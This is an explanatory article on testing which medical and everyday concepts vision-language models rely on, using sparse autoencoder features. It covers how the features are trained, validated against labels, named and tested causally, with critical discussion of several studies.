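# Testing which domain concepts a vision-language model relies on, using sparse autoencoder features

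## What is being tested: models, features and three kinds of claim

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes images and text together. Some VLMs draft radiology reports from chest X-rays, and others can sort photographs of birds into species. They learn from large collections of images with accompanying text, and in most of that training nobody specifies which properties of an image the model should use. A model that diagnoses a collapsed lung may have relied on the thin line of the lung's edge, which a radiologist can point to as evidence, or on the drainage tube that a doctor inserted after the lung collapsed.

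Interpretability researchers try to settle such questions by examining the numbers that a model computes on the way from image to answer. A widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that breaks those numbers into components called features. Some features seem to match concepts that specialists use, such as a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) or blue plumage, but the match is a hypothesis. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) recommends features as a source of hypotheses about how a medical model might fail, and warns that features cannot by themselves establish that the model's recommendation is correct or safe.

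### Two types of model, and where to look inside them

A contrastive VLM compares images with text. The best-known one is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a vector, a list of numbers. Training on a batch of N images and their captions raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs, so that their vectors point in more nearly the same direction, and lowers it for the N² − N false pairs. To classify an X-ray with the trained model, a user writes two captions, "pneumothorax" (air that has leaked around a lung and collapsed it) and "no pneumothorax", and picks the one whose vector is closer to the image's. CheXzero, a contrastive model for chest X-rays, can classify images this way without labelled examples. According to Razzaq, Taj and Iqbal (2026), in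 *Multimodal AI in Healthcare*, its developers trained CLIP further on about 200,000 X-rays paired with their reports.

A generative VLM writes text about an image. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, whose design several medical models copy. LLaVA takes its image encoder from CLIP and multiplies the encoder's output vectors by a trained matrix to make them the same length as a language model's word vectors. The language model receives the results as if they were words and continues the sequence with its answer. MAIRA-2, which writes reports on chest X-rays, has a similar structure. It turns each X-ray into 1,369 image tokens (a token is one item in the input sequence) and passes them to a 32-layer language model. *Large AI Models in Dental Healthcare* (2026) points out that general assistants that accept pictures, such as Gemini, are also generative because their main output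 is language.

An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one image patch, token or whole image. In CLIP and models that borrow its design, the image encoder cuts the picture into a grid of patches and computes an activation for each patch at every layer. A feature found in these patch activations can show which part of the lung made it fire. The encoder also uses a special summary token or an average over the patches to produce one vector for the whole picture, called the pooled image embedding. A contrastive model compares this vector with text, so it is the activation closest to the model's answer. *MedSAE* (2025) examined the embeddings of MedCLIP, a contrastive model for chest X-rays. Pooling loses information about location because a small finding shares one vector with everything else in the picture.

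In a generative model, researchers can also read the layers of the language model, where image and text mix. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, read MAIRA-2 at layer 15, near the middle, where each token has an activation of 4,096 numbers. They kept only the last of the 1,369 image tokens from each X-ray, because interpreting the earlier ones would have meant interpreting an incomplete image. They also kept text tokens, including those from any earlier report on the same patient and from the findings section itself. One feature was described as "Mentions and descriptions of atelectasis" (lung tissue that has lost its air and shrunk), and another fires on "however" in clinical findings. Because the researchers kept both image and text tokens, a feature from this layer may respond to a finding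 in the picture, to a sentence about the finding, or to both.

### Concepts as directions

A single neuron, which is one number in the activation, usually does not correspond to a single concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows neurons in CLIP that fire for a range of unrelated objects, from cellphones to rulers. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

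The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent far more concepts than its activation has numbers. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains that a model can do this if concepts share numbers and few concepts are present at once. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the model had to record effusion, pacemaker and scoliosis (a curved spine). It could represent them as three arrows on a flat sheet, 120 degrees apart. Each number would then take part in at least two concepts and mean nothing alone, but the direction of the activation would still show which concept was present. If effusion and pacemaker occurred together, however, their arrows would add up to an arrow midway between them, no longer than either, and it would not be obvious which concepts were present.

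On this view a concept is a direction in the space of activations, and its strength is how far an activation reaches along that direction. *From Stories to Features* (2026) traces the idea to 2013 work on word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". An SAE searches for such directions without labels. It learns a large set of directions, called the dictionary, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. A feature is one unit of the SAE. It has a direction, which it adds to the rebuilt activation, and a strength with which it fires on a given input. In the CLIP experiments, SAE features responded to a much narrower range of inputs than neurons did, and one feature fired for parrots.

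This procedure does not guarantee that a feature will match a concept people have a word for. SAE training commonly aims for many directions, nearly at right angles to one another, with few active at a time. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) argues that these conditions may be necessary for features that people can understand, but are not sufficient. In its experiments on image encoders, using photographs of birds and everyday objects, the standard quality measures for SAEs did not correlate with one another or with a score for how well a written description of a feature predicts where it fires. Some concepts may not fit a single direction, and *From Stories to Features* cites work in which one vector captures a concept only coarsely.

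In contrastive models, a concept's direction in images may differ from its direction in text. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained separate SAEs on the image and text embeddings of CLIP and three similar models, then looked for pairs of features that fire together on a photograph and its caption. An image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but their directions were 0.42 apart on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 a right angle. The study used everyday photographs, but if X-rays behave the same way, a researcher cannot assume that the vector for the words "pleural effusion" marks effusion in an image.

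### What makes a domain concept hard

A domain concept is a property that specialists in a field recognise and name, such as pleural effusion or a Gleason pattern, which grades how glands grow in prostate cancer. Anyone can check whether a feature fires on parrots, but checking whether it fires on effusion takes a radiologist or existing labels from one. Razzaq and colleagues list the scarcity of expert labels as one of the main obstacles for medical VLMs. Many of these models therefore learn from existing clinical reports.

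The distinctions are also subtle, and contrastive training can work against them. Razzaq and colleagues describe the problem that led to MedCLIP. Reports on two healthy patients may have the same content, yet standard training treats one patient's X-ray and the other's report as a false pair and pushes them apart. This favors encoding whatever else distinguishes the patients, whether or not it is clinical. MedCLIP replaces the strict pairing with a softer one that accounts for medical meaning.

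Findings also often occur together. Heart failure can enlarge the heart and put fluid in the lungs, so a feature that fires on enlarged hearts will predict fluid fairly well even if it doesn't respond to the fluid itself. Everyday objects occur together too, but a photographer can easily find a parrot without a cage, while a hospital can't readily find patients who have only one consequence of heart failure.

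The remaining difficulty is naming the features. For everyday photographs, researchers can show a general model the images on which a feature fires and ask what they have in common. Bouzid and colleagues did not trust general GPT-4 models to read chest X-rays, so they named MAIRA-2's features from the accompanying text alone. *MedSAE* used MedGemma, a medical model, and still got names such as "Normal adult chest radiograph", which fits any healthy patient and is therefore too broad to be much use in a test. Doctors may also disagree about a name. Metzger and colleagues imagine a feature that fires on "chest pain", "ST segment" (part of a heart tracing) and "troponin" (a blood marker of heart damage), which one physician might label myocardial infarction and another unstable angina.

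### Three claims about one X-ray

Suppose a VLM receives a chest X-ray and reports a pneumothorax. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, which shows up on later images, so the tube and the diagnosis frequently appear together in a hospital's archive. An SAE feature activates strongly on this X-ray and on many others with the same diagnosis. "The model uses the concept of pneumothorax" could mean any of the following.

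1. *The concept is readable from the activations.* Given only the activations, someone can tell X-rays with a pneumothorax from X-rays without one. The standard check is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read the concept from the whole activation. No SAE is necessary.
2. *This feature tracks the concept and not a correlate.* It fires on a pneumothorax with no tube in sight, and stays quiet when a tube is present but the lung has re-expanded.
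3. *The model's output depends on this feature.* Take away the feature's contribution, and the model becomes less likely to report a pneumothorax. Taking away a comparable feature does not have that effect.

Evidence for one of these claims is often presented as evidence for the next. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) provides names that help to keep the steps apart, although the network it studied is not a VLM and reconstructs the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in the Antarctic ice. A candidate feature is one that is associated with a concept in the data used for the search. It becomes a validated feature if the association holds on held-out data and when researchers compare cases that are alike in other respects. A validated feature is causal if altering it changes a stated output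 more than altering matched controls in the same way does. The feature in the X-ray example is so far a candidate, and the tube could explain everything about it.

In the neutrino network, a linear probe could predict how large the network's error would be, with an AUROC of 0.925 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), but no single feature passed validation for that quantity. So a concept can be readable even when no single feature tracks it. Another feature did track a concept, bright events with little noise, with an AUROC of 0.91 on held-out data. Removing it raised the error in the network's direction estimate by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for removing unrelated features with similar firing rates. Replacing the entire activation with an average shifted the estimate by about 56 degrees. The part of the network that computes direction therefore barely used the concept, even though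 it was readable from that part's input.

Conversely, one feature rose with brightness on average but failed the validation tests, and setting it to zero increased the error by 15 degrees on bright, clean events. So an intervention can have a large effect without showing that the feature represents the concept in its label.

The researchers then trained a second output on the same activations to estimate how wrong the predicted direction would be, and this output did depend on the feature for bright, clean events. A causal claim therefore has to specify which output the feature affects. In a contrastive VLM, the output might be the similarity between an X-ray and the caption "pneumothorax"; in a generative one, it might be a sentence in the report or the answer to a direct question. A feature could affect one of these outputs and not another. Conclusions also depend on the layer tested. No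 feature for depth in the detector passed the tests at the network's last layer, but one at layer 2 passed with an AUROC of 0.986, so a failed search at one layer is weak evidence about the rest of a model.

We cannot learn from a particle-physics network how often one of the three claims holds in a VLM while another fails. Its developers also had an advantage that radiology lacks, because their data were simulated and they knew the true direction of every neutrino.

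### Methods before sparse autoencoders

Earlier methods mostly addressed one claim at a time. Saliency maps, such as Grad-CAM (2017), colour the regions of an image that mattered most for a prediction. On the X-ray above, a bright patch over the collapsed lung may also cover the tube, in which case the map can't show which of the two mattered. Network dissection (2017) used labelled images to match individual neurons to concepts, but some neurons were polysemantic. Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018. A person collects examples of a concept, such as striped things, and the method finds the direction in activation space that separates them from other images. The person has to name the concept in advance, whereas an SAE can find features that nobody thought to look for.

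Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, object that such methods produce hypotheses without testing them. They draw a comparison with genetics, where researchers had to alter a gene and watch the trait, because observing that the two went together was not enough. They argue that explaining a vision model requires features that people can interpret, a way to alter those features precisely, and a procedure that works on existing models. The last condition rules out concept bottleneck models in their original form, which have the concepts built in and so require retraining. They also say that concept activation vectors reveal only correlations, which is a little harsh, because the 2018 method also calculates how a class score would respond to a small step along the concept's direction. However, that calculation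 measures only sensitivity and does not test what the model does when the concept is removed.

SAEs meet all three requirements, since each feature has a direction that a researcher can remove from the activation. Stevens and colleagues use this to suppress a feature for blue feathers, which changes a classifier's prediction from "blue jay" to a similar bird without blue plumage. Their requirements don't include the matched control that Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues insist on. If suppressing another feature of similar strength would also have changed the prediction, the experiment shows that the classifier is easy to disturb but provides little evidence about the role of blue feathers.

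## How features are extracted from a model's activations

Features such as the one for blue feathers come from training an SAE, and the training settings determine which concepts can become features. If a search finds no pneumothorax feature, the VLM may not represent pneumothorax, or the SAE may not have learned a feature for it.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

Researchers run a trained VLM, with its weights fixed, on a collection of images and save the activations at one layer. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) used 50,000 pairs, each consisting of an everyday photograph and a question about it. Each patch or token counts as a separate example, so a collection of that size gives an SAE millions of examples.

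Activations are usually normalised next, meaning rescaled to a standard average length. They are much longer at some layers than at others, and rescaling lets the same training settings work at every layer. Many SAEs also subtract a learned vector b, roughly the average activation, so that features describe how an image differs from the average.

The encoder then computes how strongly each feature fires on an activation x:

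h = ReLU(E(x − b) + e)

The matrix E has one row per feature. Multiplying by it gives every feature a raw score, the vector e shifts the scores up or down, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. The result h is the list of firing strengths. The decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

x̂ = Dh + b

Each column of D is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a sum of directions weighted by their strengths. Training adjusts E, D, e and b to make a loss as small as possible, which in the original design is

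loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_F)

where F is the number of features. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the sum, called the L1 penalty, makes firing costly. Designers usually fix the length of every column of D at 1. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every direction, without becoming any sparser.

The model in the earlier example has two numbers per activation and three arrows, 120 degrees apart, for effusion, pacemaker and scoliosis. If the arrows have length 1 and serve as both the rows of E and the columns of D, with b and e at zero, then effusion alone at strength 2 gives raw scores of 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. If effusion and pacemaker are both present at strength 1, each scores 0.5 because their arrows partly cancel, and the rebuilt activation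 is half as long as the original.

### What the sparsity rules change

The L1 penalty also shrinks feature activations. Suppose only one feature fires, with activation h, and the concept's true strength is a. The loss is then (a − h)² + λh, which is smallest at h = a − λ/2. The SAE therefore understates every strength by λ/2 and misses any concept weaker than that, which in radiology could include faint findings.

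A TopK SAE keeps the k largest scores for each activation and sets the rest to zero. It drops the penalty, so the scores it keeps are not shrunk. Batra and colleagues used k = 50 with about 32,000 features per layer. But an almost empty patch gets as many features as a crowded one. BatchTopK pools the scores of a whole batch of B activations and keeps the B × k largest, so k becomes an average and complicated activations can use more features. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the pooling, because otherwise one patient's features would depend on which other patients were in the batch. JumpReLU also lets the number of features vary, but learns a separate threshold for each feature.

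Matryoshka SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations from nested sets of features, for instance the first 1,000, then the first 8,000, then all of them. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors from each set. Because the early features must reconstruct the activations reasonably well on their own, they tend to represent broad concepts, and later features can add detail. Bouzid and colleagues chose this design for MAIRA-2. It can be combined with any of the sparsity rules, and Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) combined it with BatchTopK in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*.

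### Choices that limit the hypotheses

An SAE describes only the layer and activations it was trained on, so one trained on pooled embeddings cannot be used to test hypotheses about where in the image a feature fires. In a generative model, the type of token also matters. Batra and colleagues trained separate SAEs on image tokens, text tokens and both. They preferred text tokens, whose activations stay closer to those of the original language model but already contain information from the image. An SAE trained on text tokens suits questions about what the model uses to generate an answer. It may have no feature for a finding that the image encoder encoded but that did not reach the text tokens.

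Dictionary width determines how finely the SAE can separate concepts. Kulkarni and colleagues used 65,536 features for CLIP activations of 1,024 numbers, a ratio of 64 to 1. Batra and colleagues used a ratio of about 8 to 1 for the LLaVA-MORE model. The number of active features, k, also matters. If the feature for a small lung nodule has only the 60th-highest score in an activation and k is 50, it stays inactive even though the dictionary contains it.

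The training images may matter most for a specialised field. Representing a direction that never appears in the training data doesn't lower an SAE's loss, so an SAE trained on everyday photographs is unlikely to learn a feature for pneumothorax, even if the VLM itself was trained on X-rays. Training on domain images fixes this, but an SAE trained on a hospital's archive may also learn features for that hospital's scanners and markers. Those features can be useful when the hypothesis is that the VLM relies on a shortcut.

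### Splitting, absorption and dead features

Widening a dictionary often splits a broad feature into narrower ones, in addition to adding missing concepts. Kulkarni and colleagues give an example from language models, where "math" splits into separate features for algebra and geometry. In a chest X-ray model, an effusion feature might split into features for small and large effusions, or for left and right ones. Removing one of these would then have only a modest effect on the model's report, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't rely on effusion.

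Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for effusion and another for effusion with a chest tube. If the narrower feature's direction already includes effusion, then on an X-ray showing effusion and a tube, firing that feature alone reconstructs the activation as well as firing both, with one fewer feature. Training therefore tends to stop the general effusion feature from firing on patients with tubes. The feature then looks like an effusion detector that misses some cases for no apparent reason, and those are exactly the cases needed to test for confounding.

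A dead feature never fires. In a TopK SAE, a feature whose score never reaches the top k gets no training signal from the reconstruction, so it can stay dead permanently. Common remedies are to reinitialize dead features or train them on what the active features failed to reconstruct. Features can also seem dead because the images lack the concept. Batra and colleagues ran a VLM on general photographs, using dictionaries that came from language models, and almost half of the features did not respond to visual input.

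Kulkarni and colleagues measured how many concepts a wide dictionary misses. They trained their SAE on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and used an automatic tool called CLIP-Dissect to give each feature the best-fitting label from a list. The 65,536 features covered 96.3 percent of a list of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 55.3 percent of 7,827 concepts related to ImageNet and 28.0 percent of 20,000 common English words. These figures probably understate what the dictionary contains, because each feature gets only one label, so a concept that always ranks second to a near-synonym counts as missing, and because many common words don't name anything visible.

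If the SAE's dictionary truly has no feature for a concept, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. The concept may be spread over several features, absorbed by a narrower one, too weak to enter the top k, or absent from the images used to train the SAE. A linear probe can check whether the full activation contains the information, and a concept activation vector can supply a direction to test without a dictionary. Another SAE with a different width, or just a different random initialization, may also contain the feature.

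### Checking the reconstruction

If x̂ is a poor copy of x, the features describe something other than the model's activations. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation, and 1 − FVU is the fraction of variance explained. FVU is 0 for an SAE that reconstructs activations perfectly and 1 for one that always returns the average. Batra and colleagues computed FVU on held-out data. On LLaVA-MORE, SAEs trained on text tokens had the lowest error, and SAEs that started from random weights had the highest.

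A sparse autoencoder can have a low FVU and still miss a rare finding. If a finding appears on 2 percent of X-rays and accounts for 5 percent of the variation in their activations, leaving it out raises the FVU by only about 0.001. Conversely, features that nobody can name may still carry information. Kulkarni and colleagues report that reconstruction got worse when they deleted the features that were hardest to interpret or to steer with.

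The more direct check is to put x̂ in place of x inside the VLM, let the model run on, and compare its output with the original. For a contrastive model, one can compare classification accuracy before and after the swap. For a generative model, the usual measure is the loss on the next word, which rises when the model gives lower probability to the correct text. Because the raw rise is difficult to judge, researchers often express it as the share of the loss recovered:

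(loss without the activation − loss with x̂) ÷ (loss without the activation − original loss)

"Without the activation" means that the activation is replaced with zeros or an average. A value of 1 means that using the reconstruction in place of the original activation did not worsen the model's predictions. Most words in a radiology report are routine, so the average over all words can be close to 1 even if the model has stopped mentioning small pneumothoraces. It therefore makes sense to repeat the check on the images and sentences that involve the concept under test.

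The results of Chiaburu and colleagues suggest that a dictionary can pass both checks and still be hard to interpret. Kulkarni and colleagues scored their 65,536 features on two other properties. The first score measured how well a feature's label fitted it. For the second, they set the feature to a high value while LLaVA described a blank white picture in one word, then measured how close that word was to the label. Only 18.8 percent of the features were above average on both scores. Their figures also imply that 49 percent of the features with above-average label scores were above average on the second score, against 41 percent of the rest. A feature with a well-fitting label was therefore only slightly more likely to change the output in the expected way.

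### Labelling neurons instead

One can avoid the reconstruction problem by studying the network's own neurons. Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, did this for the image encoder of Mammo-CLIP, a contrastive model for mammograms. With two radiologists, they compiled 763 concepts, 369 of them from mammography and the rest from everyday life. Mammo-CLIP's two encoders gave every pair of a test image and a concept a similarity, while the researchers recorded how strongly each neuron fired on each image. Each neuron then received the concept with the highest score:

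score = log(probability of the concept on the neuron's top images) − λ log(probability of the concept overall)

The subtraction keeps a concept that suits almost every mammogram from being the best match everywhere. With the average similarity in a layer as the threshold, the encoder had picked up 298 concepts and missed 465. Of the missed concepts, 129 were related to mammography, and 54 of those remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. Among the remaining concepts, 24 belong to ultrasound or MRI, and six concern architectural distortion, a subtle sign that can indicate cancer.

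The labels are less precise than they look. The five best labels for one neuron all contained the word "calcification", but a radiologist could confirm only three of them on the neuron's top images. Another, "stable calcification", can't be judged from a single image, because stability requires comparison with an earlier one. Salahuddin and colleagues suspect that labels are sometimes matched to a neuron by keyword rather than by finding. Four of a second neuron's top five images showed breast implants, which suggests that it responds to them, but so did half of the 84 images in that test. Five images picked at random would include at least four with implants nearly one time in five.

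The study also compared this encoder with one trained on ImageNet, which matched fewer mammography concepts. However, the study used a different labelling model for each encoder. The ImageNet encoder's labels came from a general image encoder and a biomedical text encoder that were pretrained separately, so poor labelling could explain part of the difference.

Labelling neurons takes about an hour and a half of computing and needs no new dictionary. But neurons tend to respond to several things at once, which labelling doesn't change, and the method can find only concepts on the list. Salahuddin and colleagues did not alter any neurons, so none of their results are causal.

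### Adding a fixed list of concepts

A researcher with a particular hypothesis may not want to wait for an SAE to find the concept. Hybrid methods reserve part of the dictionary for a list chosen in advance and leave the rest free. Kulkarni and colleagues start with a finished SAE, give each feature the two scores described above, and keep the best 30,000 or so. They then add one unit for each listed concept that the remaining features lack. In simplified notation, the new reconstruction is

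x̂ = D′h′ + b + C·top5(c)

where h′ holds the strengths of the surviving features, c holds the scores of the added concepts, and C contains the concepts' directions. Only the five highest concept scores enter the sum. No person labels any images. A CLIP model estimates how well each concept fits each image, and the new units learn to match those estimates. A further training step feeds x̂ back through the concept encoder and checks that the same concepts come out.

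On LLaVA-1.5, the average label score rose from 0.154 to 0.244 and the average steering score from 0.198 to 0.261. Much of the gain came from pruning, since the surviving SAE features alone scored 0.238 on labels and 0.263 on steering. The new concept units scored 0.323 on labels and 0.231 on steering. The label score somewhat favours the new units because CLIP models supplied both their training targets and the test. For a medical version, the CLIP model would have to recognise the medical concepts, or the units would learn its mistakes.

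*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) supervises both the presence and the location of a concept. For each image, one model detects whether a concept such as a beard is present, and another outlines it. An encoder learns to predict both from an image classifier's activation, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the activation from those predictions. Another 36 units, with no assigned concepts, then learn to reconstruct the remainder, as in an ordinary SAE. In a test on photographs of faces, all the concepts were facial, so concept units that encoded only their concepts should reconstruct the face better than the background. The background error was about 1.4 to 1.5 times the face error, compared with about 1.0 times for an earlier method that supervised only presence.

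Ding and colleagues also raised the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" on men the classifier had misclassified as women, which corrected many of the errors. However, they don't report a control that made similar changes to unrelated concepts. The concept scores are close to supervised probes. The method also needs concepts that someone can outline. A pleural effusion might qualify, but a diffuse change in lung texture would be difficult to outline. Errors in the automatic labels would also pass into the dictionary.

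### Adapting a dictionary from the language model

A generative VLM is usually built from an existing language model, so Batra and colleagues take an SAE trained on the language model alone and continue training it on the VLM's activations. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so they can compare its direction before and after. They keep the features that respond to visual input and are among the quarter whose directions changed most, assuming that multimodal training altered them. These changes can still be small. In the PaliGemma 2 model, the cutoff was a cosine similarity of 0.881 between the old and new directions, where 1 means no change.

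One method for finding features for spatial relations such as "left of" first selects features that fire more often on spatial questions than on general ones. It then replaces the questions with neutral prompts, such as a request to describe how the items are arranged, and discards features that stop firing. In LLaVA-MORE, 711 of about a million features passed all the filters.

The causal test removes a feature's direction from the text tokens at every layer. For ten LLaVA-MORE features, this lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions about spatial relations by 10.1 points on average, with a loss of less than one point on general visual questions. A comparison of selection rules on PaliGemma 2 shows how much the filters matter:

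| How Batra and colleagues selected the features | Change in spatial accuracy (points) | Change in general accuracy (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| At random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| More frequent firing on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| Frequent firing, visual response and changed direction | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All of these, plus the neutral prompts | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Selecting features only by how often they fired picked out ones whose removal damaged the whole model. Batra and colleagues drew the random features from the same layers as the selected ones but did not match them for firing rate or strength.

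It is also doubtful how much these features depend on the image. Replacing it with a plain grey one, while keeping the text, reduced the average activation of the spatial features by only 8.3 percent, and that of features for reading text in images by 36.8 percent. Batra and colleagues take these reductions as evidence that the features are grounded in the image, but most of the spatial features' activation evidently came from something else, perhaps the wording of the question.

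In the same study, Batra and colleagues tested whether an ordinary SAE would have done as well by training one from random weights on LLaVA-MORE's activations. They had no earlier dictionary to compare it with, so they could not look for changed directions and instead ranked features by how much more often they fired on spatial questions. The ten features they tested all came from layer 5 and fired on every example in the spatial test, but none was causally effective. Removing them one at a time raised spatial accuracy by 0.22 points on average, and no single feature changed it by more than 1.4 points. Removing features from the adapted dictionary lowered it by 10.11 points on average.

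Batra and colleagues conclude that conventional SAE training does not recover the effective features. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because it tested only ten features from a very large dictionary, and the ranking used to choose them had broken down. Many features fired on every example and tied for first place, so the ranking did not separate spatial features from ones that are always on. Useful features may have been further down the list. It is also unclear how training differed between the SAEs with random starts and the adapted ones. The main account says that only the starting weights changed, but an appendix says that the SAEs with random starts were trained on all tokens and the adapted ones on text tokens only. The ten adapted features are also listed in order of the accuracy drop they caused. If they were selected for reporting on the same basis, −10.11 is an average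 over the best cases.

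## How a feature is matched to a domain concept and named

Ranking features by how often they fire did not work for Batra and colleagues, but researchers can search a dictionary in other ways. If the images have labels, a researcher can choose a concept and rank the features by how closely their activations match its labels. Without labels, a person or a model looks at the examples on which a feature fires and describes what they have in common. Both methods identify only candidate features.

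### Ranking features against labels

Suppose ten chest X-rays have labels, and four of them show a pleural effusion. A feature fires on those four with strengths 6, 5, 1 and 0, and on the other six with strengths 4, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Researchers can measure the association in several ways:

difference in means = average strength with the concept − average strength without it

AUROC = share of pairs, one image with the concept and one without, in which the image with the concept has the higher strength (a tie counts as half)

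enrichment = share of the k strongest images that show the concept ÷ share of all images that show it

The difference in means is 3 − 1 = 2. The effusion X-ray has the higher activation in 16 of the 24 possible pairs and ties in 4, so the AUROC is (16 + 4/2)/24 = 0.75. Two of the three images with the highest activations show an effusion, compared with four of all ten, so the enrichment for k = 3 is about 1.7.

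These measures can rank the same features differently. The difference in means depends on a feature's scale, since doubling every strength doubles the difference. AUROC uses only the order of the strengths, but it undervalues narrow features. A feature that fires on a tenth of the effusion X-rays and on nothing else has an AUROC of just 0.55, because the other nine tenths tie with the X-rays that show no effusion. This feature would rank near the top by enrichment, which is useful if a wide dictionary has split effusion into several narrow features. However, enrichment ignores all images except the k on which the feature fires most strongly.

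*MedSAE* used the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0.44 in this example. The researchers correlated each feature with each class in CheXpert, a public collection of labelled chest X-rays, using 200 images per class. To see whether features specialise, they ignored the signs of a feature's correlations, turned the sizes into shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1, and computed the entropy:

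H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A feature that correlates with a single class has an entropy of 0, and one that correlates equally with n classes has an entropy of log₂ n. The dimensions of MedCLIP's own embedding averaged 2.38 and SAE features averaged 2.25, a small improvement equivalent to going from 5.2 equally correlated classes to 4.8. The researchers had also chosen the SAE settings that gave the lowest entropy on these same images. Even a perfect effusion feature couldn't reach 0, because effusion tends to occur with other findings.

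When researchers search thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched features to human annotations of photographs, such as the colour and pattern of each part of a bird. They repeated the search with an SAE that had random weights, and its scores rose as the dictionary grew. They therefore subtracted the random SAE's score from the trained one's, which corrects for chance matches but not for confounding.

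For contrastive models, a researcher can name a feature without labelled images by comparing its direction with the text vectors of a list of terms and picking the closest term. *MedSAE* does not use this method because a reliable list of medical terms is hard to build. The gap that Lee and colleagues found between image and text directions is another reason for caution.

### Describing a feature and scoring the description

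The description usually comes from a VLM that has seen the images on which the feature fires most strongly. It tends to sound plausible whether or not it is right, so it needs a test. Researchers working on language models developed one called detection scoring, which Bouzid and colleagues also used for MAIRA-2's features. It works as follows:

1. Set some images aside for testing.
2. Show a model some of the other images, including ones on which the feature fires, and ask for a short description.
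3. Give a judge, usually also a model, the description and the test images. The feature fires on half of these. The judge decides for each image whether the description applies.
4. Compare the judge's decisions with the feature's actual firing.

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. Precision is the share of accepted images on which the feature really fires, and recall is the share of firing images that the judge accepts. F1 combines the last two:

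F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the feature responds to effusion, and the test set has 100 X-rays on which it fires and 100 on which it is silent. Three descriptions might score like this:

| Description | Firing X-rays accepted | Silent X-rays accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pleural effusion | 75 | 15 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
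| Abnormal chest X-ray | 95 | 70 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Chest X-ray | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

A vague description fits nearly every image on which the feature fires, so its recall is high, but it also fits many other images, which lowers its precision. F1 partly hides the low precision. On a balanced test set, a description that fits every image still gets an F1 of 0.67, so an F1 of 0.7 means little without the precision or accuracy.

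Balanced test sets also overstate the precision a name would have in a hospital archive. If the feature fires on one X-ray in a hundred, the same judge would accept about 1,485 X-rays on which it doesn't fire for every 75 on which it does, and the precision of "pleural effusion" would fall to about 5 percent. Scores also depend on the judge's ability, since a correct name scores badly if the judge can't recognise the finding. A wrong name can score well if the namer and the judge make the same mistake.

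Chiaburu and colleagues used a more demanding test, in which the judge predicts how strongly the feature activates on each part of an image. They cut photographs into 4 × 4 grids and had LLaVA describe every square. A Gemma language model received the descriptions for five strongly activating images, along with the feature's strength on each square, and proposed a concept. It then predicted the strengths for ten more images, five strongly activating and five random, from the concept and the descriptions alone. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths.

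Average scores for 27 combinations of SAE, image encoder and photo collection ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. In one setup, shuffling the descriptions lowered the average from 0.35 to about zero, so the descriptions carried information about the features. But Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may come from poor descriptions of the squares rather than from the feature. They also asked 16 people to do a version of the task for two features, one for branches and one for water. The people's scores correlated with the model's at 0.62 across images, but with only 14 usable images, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

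### Names for medical features

For *MedSAE*, MedGemma both named the features and judged the names by detection. The SAE yielded 21 different names with an accuracy of at least 70 percent, where guessing would give 50, while the numbers in MedCLIP's embedding yielded two. Some of this gap comes from the SAE having more candidates, with 8,192 features compared to the embedding's 512 numbers. However, a larger share of the SAE features also had high accuracies, and that share fell when the researchers shuffled the names among the features.

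Several of the 21 names combine things that detection can't separate. One name, which scored 73 percent accuracy, describes a severe right-sided pneumothorax, air under the skin and "multiple lines/tubes in place". The judge might get most of the images right whichever of these the feature responds to.

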